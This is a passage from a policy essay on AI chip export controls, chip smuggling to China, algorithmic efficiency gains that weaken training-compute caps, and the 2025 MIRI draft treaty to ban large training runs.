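A seller needs a licence to send a controlled chip to Macau or to any country under a US arms embargo, a group that includes China, Iran and Russia. The seller also needs one to send a chip to a company headquartered in any of those places, even if the chip goes to an office elsewhere. In 2023 BIS extended the requirement to dozens of other countries because it feared chips might travel on from them to China. The rules cover resale from one foreign country to another. They also cover chips made in Taiwan, because the United States claims authority over foreign products made with American technology.

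In January 2025, in its last week in office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, the closest any government has come to a worldwide system of chip quotas. The rule would have extended licensing to the whole world. Eighteen close allies could have bought chips almost freely. Most other countries would each have had a quota of 790 million points of total processing performance through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s, with more available to companies that met security conditions.

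Chip companies protested, as did allied governments, which objected to limits that Washington had set for them without negotiation. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) recounts. The episode therefore provides no evidence on whether quotas would have worked.

Policy on direct sales to China also kept changing. The administration let H20 sales resume in July 2025, but the Chinese government then restricted imports of the chip. In December 2025 Trump said that Nvidia could sell China the H200, which is as fast as the H100 at arithmetic and has more memory. BIS moved from refusing nearly all licences for such chips to judging each application separately. *Regulations and implications of selling NVIDIA's H200 chips* put possible sales at 700,000 to 900,000 chips.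 But shipments stalled while the Chinese government promoted domestic hardware, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026* (2026).

The United States next announced tighter controls on 16 November 2026, three days before Trump met the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, in Shenzhen (BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). Until then, Chinese companies could generally use foreign data centres to rent chips they were not allowed to buy. The new rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), requires a licence to supply chips to any data centre that provides a significant amount of compute to companies based in embargoed countries. Data centres already doing so have 90 days to get a licence. Sellers also need a licence for most shipments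 to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that chips will be diverted. American-owned companies in those five countries are exempt if the exporter reports the shipment.

Morrison Foerster give the threshold for "significant" compute as 12 million points of total processing performance, counting linked data centres together:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

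At 40% of their 16-bit peak, that many chips would take about 39 days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP and more than ten years to reach 10²⁶. The limit is therefore strict by the standards of frontier training and close to the bans that campaigners proposed in 2023. The rule exempts systems that recommend products or posts, so applying it requires knowing what a customer's chips are doing. BIS relies on data centres and exporters to investigate their customers, with no technical check of the kind a treaty would need.

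### How many chips reached China anyway

The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, guessed in October 2023 that smugglers would bring hundreds of controlled AI chips into China that year, or perhaps a few thousand (CNAS, 2023). Later estimates are far higher.

| Estimate | Period | Central figure | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS, 2025 | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 20,000–800,000 |
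| Zakaria, ChinaTalk | Through 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | Through 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000–1.6 million |

Epoch AI's central estimate equals about a third of all the AI compute in China and 3% of the world's. Its researchers estimated the total in two ways. They first listed the publicly alleged cases of chips leaving legal supply chains, which add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents, and then adjusted for false allegations, chips that never reached China and undiscovered cases.

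A simplified version of the calculation shows how much depends on the undiscovered cases. Suppose half of the 282,000 reached China, and investigators had found a quarter of all the smuggling:

141,000 ÷ 0.25 = 564,000 H100-equivalents

The total would be about 176,000 if investigators had found 80% of it, and 1.4 million if they had found only 10%. Epoch AI's full model gives about 530,000 from this side, with a range of 180,000 to 1.6 million. Nobody can observe the share that investigators miss, so the researchers based their 25% figure partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud.

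The second approach starts from the black market inside China. The researchers multiplied the number of sellers that journalists had reported, between about 38 and 150 in 2024, by the number of chips each might sell in a year, then added an allowance for buyers who arranged their own imports. This gave about 700,000 H100-equivalents, which the published figure combines with the result of the first approach. CNAS (2025) also used evidence from sellers, including 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The sellers' stated stocks implied a total of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024, though CNAS called the data patchy and probably unreliable.

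The three estimates are not fully independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI borrowed much of the CNAS method for its second approach. An error in the original assumptions about sellers could affect all three.

Trade statistics offer a more independent check. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, compared Chinese and Malaysian customs records for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Countries' trade figures often disagree for innocent reasons, such as different rules for goods in transit, but a sixfold difference is hard to explain that way.

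Individual records add up to much less than the large estimates, which are still mostly inferred from a small amount of direct evidence. C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group that investigates illicit trade, found 50 suspicious shipments of restricted Nvidia chips between 2023 and 2025, together worth about $13.4 million. It also found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips in about six months. C4ADS counted only chips that documents named explicitly, and considers it almost certain that the true volume is higher.

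### Prosecutions and the Senate hearing

Two cases account for almost nine-tenths of the chips on Epoch AI's list. In the larger one, US prosecutors charged several employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, with diverting $2.5 billion of servers through another company. The indictment alleges that most of the servers that company ordered went to China, including $510 million worth in April and May 2025. In a much smaller case, a plea deal indicates that a company called Hao Global got 1,776 H100s into China, less than 1% of the total on the list. Most of the other allegations have yet to be proved in court.

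The second large case concerns Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore that the Commerce and Justice Departments have been investigating since 2024. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but that Nvidia's own inventory found only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Comparing the two figures, as the IAEA compares records with inventories of nuclear material, leaves about 50,000 chips unaccounted for. Like a gap in a plutonium account, this discrepancy needs explaining but doesn't show where the material went. Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of the missing chips went to China.

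Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) described this as the first time he had acknowledged smuggling to China. Huang maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls and was strengthening its safeguards, and he blamed a "very complicated" supply chain (The Straits Times, *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling*, 2026).

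Both of Huang's statements could be true. Nvidia sells many of its chips to server makers, who sell to cloud companies and distributors, so a chip can change hands several times after a lawful first sale. Senators from both parties were unconvinced. Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, accused Huang of putting national security at risk for profit and asked why the government had let him (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). The committee authorised a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in case he did not appear voluntarily on 17 December (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*).

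### The agency that polices the trade

BIS had fewer than 600 staff and a budget of about $191 million in the 2025 fiscal year. Nvidia's sales in the year to January 2025 were $130.5 billion, nearly 700 times that budget. Many of those sales were to American customers and needed no licence, but BIS also polices exports of machine tools, sensors, aircraft parts and thousands of other products. Megaspeed alone imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2022 and 2025, about 24 times the agency's annual budget.

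BIS is most thinly staffed where the risk is greatest. In 2023 a single officer covered all of Southeast Asia and Australia. Congress substantially raised the agency's budget for 2026, to $235 million, but that is still tiny compared with the trade. By comparison, Shavit calculated that a training treaty would need about 232 inspectors who did nothing but examine chips.

BIS does not fully control its own policy either. Its press release on the November rule, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), states that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release. The administration was divided over chip sales at the time.

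Other countries can make up for some of this weakness. Malaysia, under pressure from Washington, began requiring permits for shipments of American AI chips in 2025. Its customs officers seized 72 servers at Kuala Lumpur airport in June 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026). They later stopped a shipment worth $12.2 million, according to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026). Each seizure was worth well under 1% of the gap in the trade statistics, but countries that chips pass through can take steps, such as opening shipments, that American officials cannot.

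CSIS's *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance* recommends that the US government certify chip distributors, require approved shipping companies and replace paper documents with digital ones that officials can trace. Together these measures would record a chip's journey from factory to first owner, but they would reveal less about what happens to it in the years after delivery.

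### Bills to track chips after export

The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, covers AI chips after delivery. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. It would require the Commerce Secretary, within a year of enactment, to mandate a "chip security mechanism" for exported AI chips, which is a way to check whether anyone has diverted them. The secretary could choose among several methods, including periodic inspections, company statements and using signal delay to check a chip's location.

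That choice could make the law much weaker than its name suggests. If Commerce accepted company statements, it would learn little from a dishonest owner. Rehman, who has no legal training, points out that the text also doesn't require inspections to be random or at short notice. The criticism is sound, because sampling works only if the owner can't predict and prepare for it. The requirement would apply when someone exported or transferred a chip, so it would not cover the millions of chips already in place unless they moved again.

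The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored it, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could meet the requirements (Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026)). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm his account. Existing prototypes of location checks make his account plausible.

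Congress considered two related bills alongside the Chip Security Act. The AI Overwatch Act, as introduced, would let Congress review and block sales of advanced AI chips to China, much as it can with major arms sales. The MATCH Act would press allied countries to adopt controls on chipmaking machines as strict as the American ones. On 8 December 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the annual defence bill, which Congress passes nearly every year. The House's bill included all three measures, and Congress was on track to pass it within days, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026).

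### China's own chips

Tracking US exports would not cover chips made in China. The best chip from Huawei, the largest Chinese producer, has about half the performance of an H100, and the company will produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, according to Epoch AI. Its main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory. Without access to foreign memory, Huawei's output could fall to around 1% of Nvidia's by 2028 (Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*).

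*China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, reached similar figures even when it assumed very rapid growth. If Huawei made 800,000 chips in 2025, two million in 2026 and four million in 2027, its computing power would still fall from 5% to 2% of Nvidia's. American controls on chipmaking equipment have left Huawei's manufacturer, SMIC, several generations behind TSMC.

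Huawei nevertheless expected about $12 billion of AI chip revenue in 2026, up from $7.5 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026). Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* argues that the controls coincided with faster Chinese chip production and encouraged developers to use compute more efficiently. But the Chinese government had been subsidising a domestic chip industry for years before 2022 and has since discouraged purchases from Nvidia, so it is hard to tell how much of the growth the controls caused.

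Huawei's chip production, though small, matters more for a treaty than for a race. A government trying to stay ahead can be satisfied if its rival makes 4% as much computing power, but an inspector enforcing a cap has to account for all the chips, however small the share. *Regulations and implications of selling NVIDIA's H200 chips* cites an average estimate that Huawei could make the equivalent of 390,000 H200s in 2026. In groups of 1,000, those chips could complete 390 separate runs of 10²⁴ FLOP in a month. American customs records don't cover them, so a register would need inspectors in Chinese factories.

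### What an international register could expect

The export controls have limited China's access to compute despite the smuggling. Epoch AI estimates that since 2022, 72% of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips China makes itself. The controls don't account for all of that difference, since some of it reflects how much American companies spend. But smuggled chips amounting to 3% of the world's stock have not removed the American advantage.

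Smuggling on this scale would defeat a strict compute cap. Reaching 10²⁴ FLOP in a month takes a thousand H100s, only 0.15% of Epoch AI's central estimate of the smuggled total. Reaching 10²⁶ FLOP in the same time would take 15% of that total, and the violator would need all those chips in one place. A register no more accurate than today's controls could not enforce the lower cap, but it might help to enforce the higher one if inspectors could also search for large sites.

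Smuggling might be rarer or more common under a treaty than under export controls. Selling restricted American chips is legal in China, and the Chinese government has no reason to help enforce rules designed to hold it back. If China joined a register, its customs officers and factories would report chips, and dealers could no longer advertise them openly. Legal buyers would also have less reason to use smugglers if the treaty limited training runs but let them buy chips for other work. But a government that secretly wanted to break the treaty could organise the smuggling itself, with far more money and protection than a private dealer. American export controls provide little evidence about smuggling by governments, since most known cases have involved businesses seeking a profit.

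A register would also have to cover the United States, which designs most of the chips. The Chip Security Act applies to exports, so it would leave out the 72% of AI compute that is in the country. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government cannot know how China uses compute without something like the identity checks proposed for cloud customers. The Chinese government could say the same about American data centres, and would probably demand equal access to them.

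Senator Tim Scott opened the December hearing by saying that the race "to control machine intelligence" would have a winner. Export controls are meant to help the United States win it, so Chinese negotiators would have good reason to distrust a chip register built on the same American laws and run by the same agency. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan over a similar imbalance. Technical parts of the American system, such as its scoring formula, serial numbers and location checks, could still be useful to an international agency that both governments helped to run.

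## Cheaper training and the weakening of compute limits

Better training methods and data have been lowering the compute needed to train a model of a given ability, a trend researchers call algorithmic progress. If this continues, a compute cap would not stay effective for long, even with a complete register of AI chips. Barnett (2026) writes in *The Closing Window* that a developer can build a more dangerous model without exceeding the cap, and that a government that wants to cheat on a treaty needs only a smaller hidden cluster.

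### How fast the required compute falls

The best-known estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected test results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and fitted them to a formula for how badly a model predicts text:

error = A ÷ (effective parameters)^α + B ÷ (effective tokens)^β

The effective numbers are the real ones multiplied by factors that grow every year. Those factors capture how much better a newer model does than an older one with the same parameters and training text. The best fit implied that the compute needed for a given performance had halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. If that rate continued, a new run would match a larger one that used older methods:

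equivalent older run = new run × 2^(months ÷ 8)

If a treaty capped training at 10²⁴ FLOP, then 27 months later a run at the cap would match a 10²⁵ FLOP run that used the methods available when the treaty began. It would match a run the size of GPT-4's after about three years, and one the size of Grok 4's after six. At the ends of the confidence interval, the tenfold gain would take 17 or 47 months. To hold capabilities steady, governments would have to lower the cap to 10²³ FLOP over those 27 months or slow the research that makes training cheaper.

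Those data end in 2023 and cover only pre-training. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) found efficiency gains of four to eight times a year across Meta's Llama models. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which produced Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, published a much higher estimate in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). That paper tracked the least compute any model had needed to reach each of several test scores between 2023 and 2025. The minimum fell 16-fold or 60-fold a year, depending on how the results are averaged. This measures how quickly others can use less compute to repeat what a leader has already done, which may be easier than going beyond it.

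Anson Ho, the first author of the 2024 study, now guesses that the fall is about tenfold a year once post-training is included, with an 80% range of twofold to fiftyfold. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho calls the evidence "pretty shoddy". Developers rarely publish their training compute, and tests become too easy for new models within a few years, so some trends are estimated from only a handful of models.

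### Whether a cap would slow the progress

All these rates describe a period when developers were also buying many more chips. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested how much of the gain depended on that growth. They removed modern improvements from a small Transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, and measured how much more compute it then needed. Together, the improvements they tested, which were introduced since 2012, reduced the compute needed by a factor of only 7.9. Adding published estimates for improvements they couldn't test brought the total to less than 100, far below the 22,000 that Ho and colleagues had found for the same period.

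Their explanation is that some inventions save more compute in larger runs. An older kind of network called an LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a Transformer to reach an easy target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extrapolating to the larger runs of 2023 gives a total efficiency gain since 2012 of about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year. Most of that gain comes from the switch to Transformers and a better balance between model size and training data.

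Progress that looked like a steady supply of new ideas may therefore have come largely from a few ideas that produced bigger gains as training runs grew. A cap would stop runs from growing, and Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on compute could substantially slow algorithmic progress. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* similarly infers that past gains would have been much smaller without more compute. If so, the 27-month example is too pessimistic. But Epoch AI points out that the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP, so applying their results to frontier models means extrapolating across about five orders of magnitude.

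A cap would do less to stop improvements in data. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using the public methods and text collections of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data had cut the required compute 12-fold, and better model designs had cut it 3.7-fold. Overall, the required compute fell 1.57-fold a year, although they expect careful selection of text to matter less for large models.

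Developers can also train a small model on a larger one's answers, which is called distillation. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the original model's abilities with 3% of its training compute. Aguirre proposed counting the larger model's compute toward a cap as well. Without such a rule, developers under a new cap could still distill existing models. This would help them catch up with those models but probably not go far beyond them.

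| Estimate | What it covers | Fall in required compute per year | Time for a tenfold fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Small pre-training runs, 2019–2025 | 1.57-fold | 5 years |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Pre-training, 2012–2023, extrapolated | 2.1-fold | 3 years |
| Ho and colleagues | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 2.8-fold | 27 months |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Llama models | 4- to 8-fold | 13–20 months |
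| Epoch AI | All training, best guess in 2026 | 10-fold | 12 months |
| MIRI | Catching up with existing models, 2023–2025 | 16- to 60-fold | 7–10 months |

### What DeepSeek's low costs mean for a cap

The Chinese company DeepSeek gave the most famous demonstration of cheap training. According to its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the full training of V3 took 2.788 million chip-hours on 2,048 H800s, versions of the H100 that Nvidia made for China. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, that comes to $5.576 million. The figure leaves out the earlier research and trial runs, so it is not what a newcomer would have to spend to develop such a model.

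V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token. It trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the usual formula gives:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

That is about a sixth of the estimate for GPT-4. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used general rules about model size and data to predict a similar total, 2.9 × 10²⁴, and concluded that DeepSeek still followed those rules.

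Training V3 would still have taken more than three times the compute allowed under a cap of 10²⁴ operations. But at DeepSeek's cost per operation, a run exactly at the cap would cost about $1.7 million and take 17 days on the company's cluster. That expense would deter few governments or companies, so a treaty with a low cap would depend almost entirely on inspection.

DeepSeek increased its training compute even as its methods became more efficient. Its V4-Pro model uses 49 billion parameters per token and was trained on more than 32 trillion tokens, according to yayajjiang's summary in *DeepSeek-V4 Technical Report*. At six FLOP per parameter per token, its training took at least 9.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, nearly three times V3's total.

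### Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

In reinforcement learning, developers reward a model for good answers after pre-training. DeepSeek spent 5,000 chip-hours on all of V3's post-training, less than 0.2% of the model's training total. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) reports that MiniMax, another Chinese developer, used 512 H800s for three weeks for the reinforcement learning of its M1 model, at a cost of $530,000. That is about 258,000 chip-hours, or about 3.7 × 10²³ FLOP if the chips ran at 40% of peak speed.

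If a treaty counted post-training as a separate run, it would fit easily under a 10²⁴ FLOP cap, even if training the original model had already used the full allowance. The gain from post-training can be large. Epoch AI estimates that early reasoning models did as well on some science and mathematics tests as ordinary models with ten times the training compute. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* notes that OpenAI's GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 because the company concentrated on post-training a smaller model.

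A cap therefore has to count every stage of training, as California's threshold does for fine-tuning. Developers would then have to divide a fixed compute budget among these stages. In experiments on small models, *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) found that the best share for reinforcement learning rose from about 20% of the budget for a model with 50 million parameters to 28% for one with 680 million. Frontier models are hundreds or thousands of times larger, so the best split for them could be quite different.

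Finished models, which a training cap does not restrict, are also getting cheaper to run. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of a given level of performance had been falling five- to tenfold a year, with better algorithms accounting for about threefold a year. Epoch AI's *Publications* page reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while its computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Inspectors who counted only chips would miss much of that growth. Barnett sees one reason for optimism, which is that if reaching dangerous abilities through longer reasoning takes a great deal of computing, only large clusters could supply it, and inspectors would already be watching those.

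### Training across many small sites

Ordinary training needs fast links between chips. Newer methods can use much slower connections because each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps before the sites combine their results. A developer could use such methods to split a forbidden run among clusters too small for inspectors to monitor. Barnett notes that frontier companies and smaller groups are still publishing improvements.

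Distributed training threatens a low cap on training compute much more than a high one. Scher and colleagues would allow clusters of up to 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites. Running at 40% of peak speed, a cluster of that size would need five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. A hundred of them together would need 18 days, or 37 if slow connections wasted half their time. With the same delays, reaching 10²⁶ FLOP in 37 days would take 10,000 clusters, which would be far harder to coordinate secretly.

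Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, since each site normally has to hold the whole model. Sixteen H100s have about 1.3 terabytes of memory. The weights of the largest open models take up about one terabyte, and training a model needs several times as much memory as running one. A memory limit might stop the simplest methods, but developers could train smaller models or find ways to split a large one between sites. Governments could also ask internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, though a competent offender might disguise it.

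### Models that anyone can download

Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, so users can run and modify them without paying for the original training. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how far these models trail the best models that companies sell access to. On 3 December 2026 the leading open model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337 on an index of AI tests, a level Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The companies selling access may have had unreleased models that reached these scores sooner.

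How far open-weight models lag behind the best closed models depends on the test. Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months on its own index. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a longer lag in cybersecurity. An earlier comparison, *How far behind are open models?*, found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune their models to public tests, so the private results may better reflect how the models perform on unfamiliar work.

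A treaty signed today could stop new training but could not recall models already released for download. Anyone who had downloaded one could keep training it, starting from an ability that may have taken far more than 10²⁴ FLOP to create. Governments would also have only a few months to act after a dangerous ability first appeared in a company's product before it reached a downloadable model.

The lag could grow if leading companies kept more of their methods secret. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) predicts that developers with less compute will catch up with the frontier, but says that secret methods or private data could weaken this effect. Secrecy would help keep a dangerous ability from spreading, but it would also make it harder for inspectors to estimate what a given amount of compute can achieve.

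### If AI systems do the research

AI systems that did AI research might reduce the compute needed for training much faster than people have. Epoch AI explains that this feedback depends on how much training efficiency improves when the total research effort ever put into software doubles. If efficiency more than doubles, each improvement can produce a larger one and progress accelerates, but if it less than doubles, progress slows down. Existing estimates of the improvement range from less than a doubling to more than one.

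Ho thinks a lack of compute would probably limit how much automated research could speed up software progress, but still gives roughly a 15% chance that such research would improve software 100,000-fold in a year. If that happened, a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP would match a run of 10²⁹ FLOP that used the previous year's methods, and regulators could not lower a compute cap fast enough to compensate.

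Other limits might slow the process. A July 2026 report listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress* argues that millions of AI researchers would still have trouble dividing their work and combining the results. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) predicts that a shortage of training data will slow the acceleration but not prevent it. Improving data may be unusually easy to automate, though. Patel and Han relay researcher Ryan Greenblatt's point that many past improvements were the kind an AI system could find by trying different data and testing the results.

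Automated research would also make interviews with researchers less useful to inspectors. Barnett notes that a trained model that could do the research would need only enough chips to run. A treaty would therefore have to take effect before such a model existed, or monitor inference as well as training.

### Why compute still matters

More efficient software has not reduced the leading AI companies' demand for hardware. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure rose from $433 million in all of 2023 to almost $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Anthropic's spending was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Much of this money pays for serving customers, so the increase doesn't prove that frontier training needs ever-larger runs.

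Efficiency helps the owners of large clusters too. When training becomes ten times cheaper, a company with a million chips can still build something that a company with a thousand cannot. Ho and colleagues found that growth in compute contributed more than better algorithms did to progress in language model pre-training between 2012 and 2023. A cap on compute would remove what was the larger source of progress in that period.

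Research also requires compute because promising ideas often fail in larger models. According to Epoch AI, Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, said that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Small runs can also understate an idea's value, as they did with the Transformer, which showed only a modest advantage over older networks at that scale. Researchers who could not run large experiments would struggle to tell which ideas were worth keeping. Limits on monitored clusters might therefore slow the discovery of better methods, even if governments did not restrict research itself.

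### Lowering the cap or testing the model

The most direct remedy is to lower the cap as training becomes more efficient, as Yudkowsky and Miotti proposed. But a single H100 can complete a run of 10²¹ FLOP in about a month, so once the cap had fallen from 10²⁴ to that level, inspectors would have to watch individual chips. The cap would reach that level in between six and seven years at the rate of efficiency gains Ho and colleagues found, in three years at Epoch AI's best guess, and in about fifteen at the rate in Patel and Han's small experiments.

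Because the rate is so uncertain, a schedule fixed in advance could be badly wrong. If the treaty halved its cap every eight months while the required compute fell tenfold a year, the cap after two years would be 1.25 × 10²³ FLOP, more than twelve times too high to hold capabilities steady. If the required compute fell only 1.57-fold a year, the same cap would be about three times stricter than necessary. An international agency could instead measure what the best models trained under the cap can do and adjust the limit each year. Governments would then have to accept repeated cuts to legal training, whereas the cap Aguirre proposed rose a hundredfold between 2023 and 2025.

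Lower size limits on unmonitored clusters would make distributed training harder, but would subject many more universities and businesses to inspection. Barnett would rather keep hardware concentrated from the start by encouraging small users to rent computing time instead of buying chips. This would preserve access to AI while leaving fewer sites to inspect. It would also give large cloud companies more control over who can use AI.

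A limit based on what a model can do would avoid the need to estimate danger from FLOP. Barnett recommends that developers report their models' abilities and that governments consider outside audits or permanent inspectors, like those at American nuclear plants. But existing tests miss important abilities, and there is no agreed way to convert a score into a level of risk. Testing a finished model may also be too late, because training leaves copies of the weights on many machines and nobody can yet prove to a rival government that every copy has been deleted.

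Inspectors could reduce that problem by testing models at intervals during training and stopping a run when a dangerous ability began to appear. They would still need a compute threshold to decide which runs to test, and it would have to be low enough to include models that better methods alone had made dangerous.

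## The 2025 draft agreement to ban large training runs

The most detailed of the nuclear-style proposals would restrict AI research as well as computing power, because a cap on training compute weakens as research finds ways to train models with less of it. Scher and colleagues published it in November 2025 for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the Californian organisation that Yudkowsky co-founded. Its fifteen articles would halt work towards superintelligence until developers can build it safely, which the drafters think could take decades.

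The November agreement grew out of *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which appeared on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a September 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president. The book argues that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. The treaty's drafters admitted that they were not policymakers or experts in international law, and described their numbers as guesses. The November agreement keeps nearly all of those numbers but gives far more power to the United States and China.

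### Who would run the agreement

The book's version would create an International Superintelligence Agency in which every member country had a vote. A council of fifteen, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, would take most decisions by majority. In the November draft, the Executive Council consists of the United States and China, which would have to agree on every decision but could invite others to join. A technical body would test models, keep the register of chips and adjust the limits. In an emergency, its director could change a limit for thirty days, after which the council would have to approve the change.

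Scher and colleagues chose this structure because most frontier development takes place in the United States and China, and a small council can revise the rules quickly. But requiring both countries to agree would let either one block an inspection of its own territory. The draft takes its "challenge inspections", short-notice visits to suspected secret sites, from the Chemical Weapons Convention. That treaty's council can stop an inspection only by a three-quarters vote, in which the suspected country takes no part. Under the draft, the American and Chinese intelligence services would have to make up for the weakness created by the veto, and the technical body would pass them everything it learned.

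Other members would have little say. An amendment would take effect as soon as the council agreed on it, whereas an amendment to the NPT binds only the countries that ratify it. American allies have already objected to the AI Diffusion Rule, a set of chip limits that Washington wrote without them. Under this draft, they would have to accept limits that Washington and Beijing could rewrite at any time.

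Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, is a special problem because China does not recognise it as a country. Taiwan is outside the NPT but lets the IAEA inspect its nuclear plants under a three-way arrangement with the United States, and the drafters suggest doing the same for its chip factories.

### What the training limits allow

Article IV of the draft agreement would ban training runs larger than 10²⁴ FLOP. Anyone could carry out a run of up to 10²² FLOP without telling the authorities. For a run between those limits, the developer would have to submit its code, its data and an estimate of the compute. The run could begin only after American and Chinese inspectors at the site had approved it in writing and checked that the code used only methods on an approved list.

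The draft sets a lower limit for post-training, 10²³ FLOP. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and anyone could download many of them. The draft counts any further training of a model older than the agreement as post-training, to limit how much people can improve these models.

The draft also closes a gap in Miotti's treaty, which defined a FLOP as a 32-bit operation. Under the draft, developers would count the actual number of operations or the 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher, so they could not halve the total by training at 8 bits.

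Article V requires countries to register and monitor every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents. If each H100 runs at 40% of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, the largest unmonitored cluster performs:

16 × 0.4 × 10¹⁵ = 6.4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second

It would reach the two main limits in:

10²² ÷ (6.4 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 1.6 million seconds ≈ 18 days

10²⁴ ÷ (6.4 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 156 million seconds ≈ 5 years

Scher and colleagues assume faster 8-bit arithmetic at 50% of peak speed. At that rate, an unmonitored cluster would take 7.3 days to reach the reporting limit and two years to reach the ban's limit. On either assumption, the cluster's owner could pass the reporting limit within weeks but would need years to pass the ban's limit.

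Someone might try to get round this by joining several small clusters. The draft counts chips as one cluster if they are in the same place, have links faster than 25 gigabits per second, or work together on a task. It also limits an unmonitored cluster's memory to that of 16 H100s, a rule missing from the book's version.

The table shows how long different owners would need, again at 40% of peak speed. It treats a home computer as one-fifth as fast as an H100, which is within the range MIRI's *Summary* gives for consumer machines.

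| Hardware | 10²² FLOP (approval needed) | 10²³ FLOP (post-training ban) | 10²⁴ FLOP (training ban) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home computer | 4 years | 40 years | 400 years |
| 16 H100s | 18 days | 6 months | 5 years |
| 1,000 H100s | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days |
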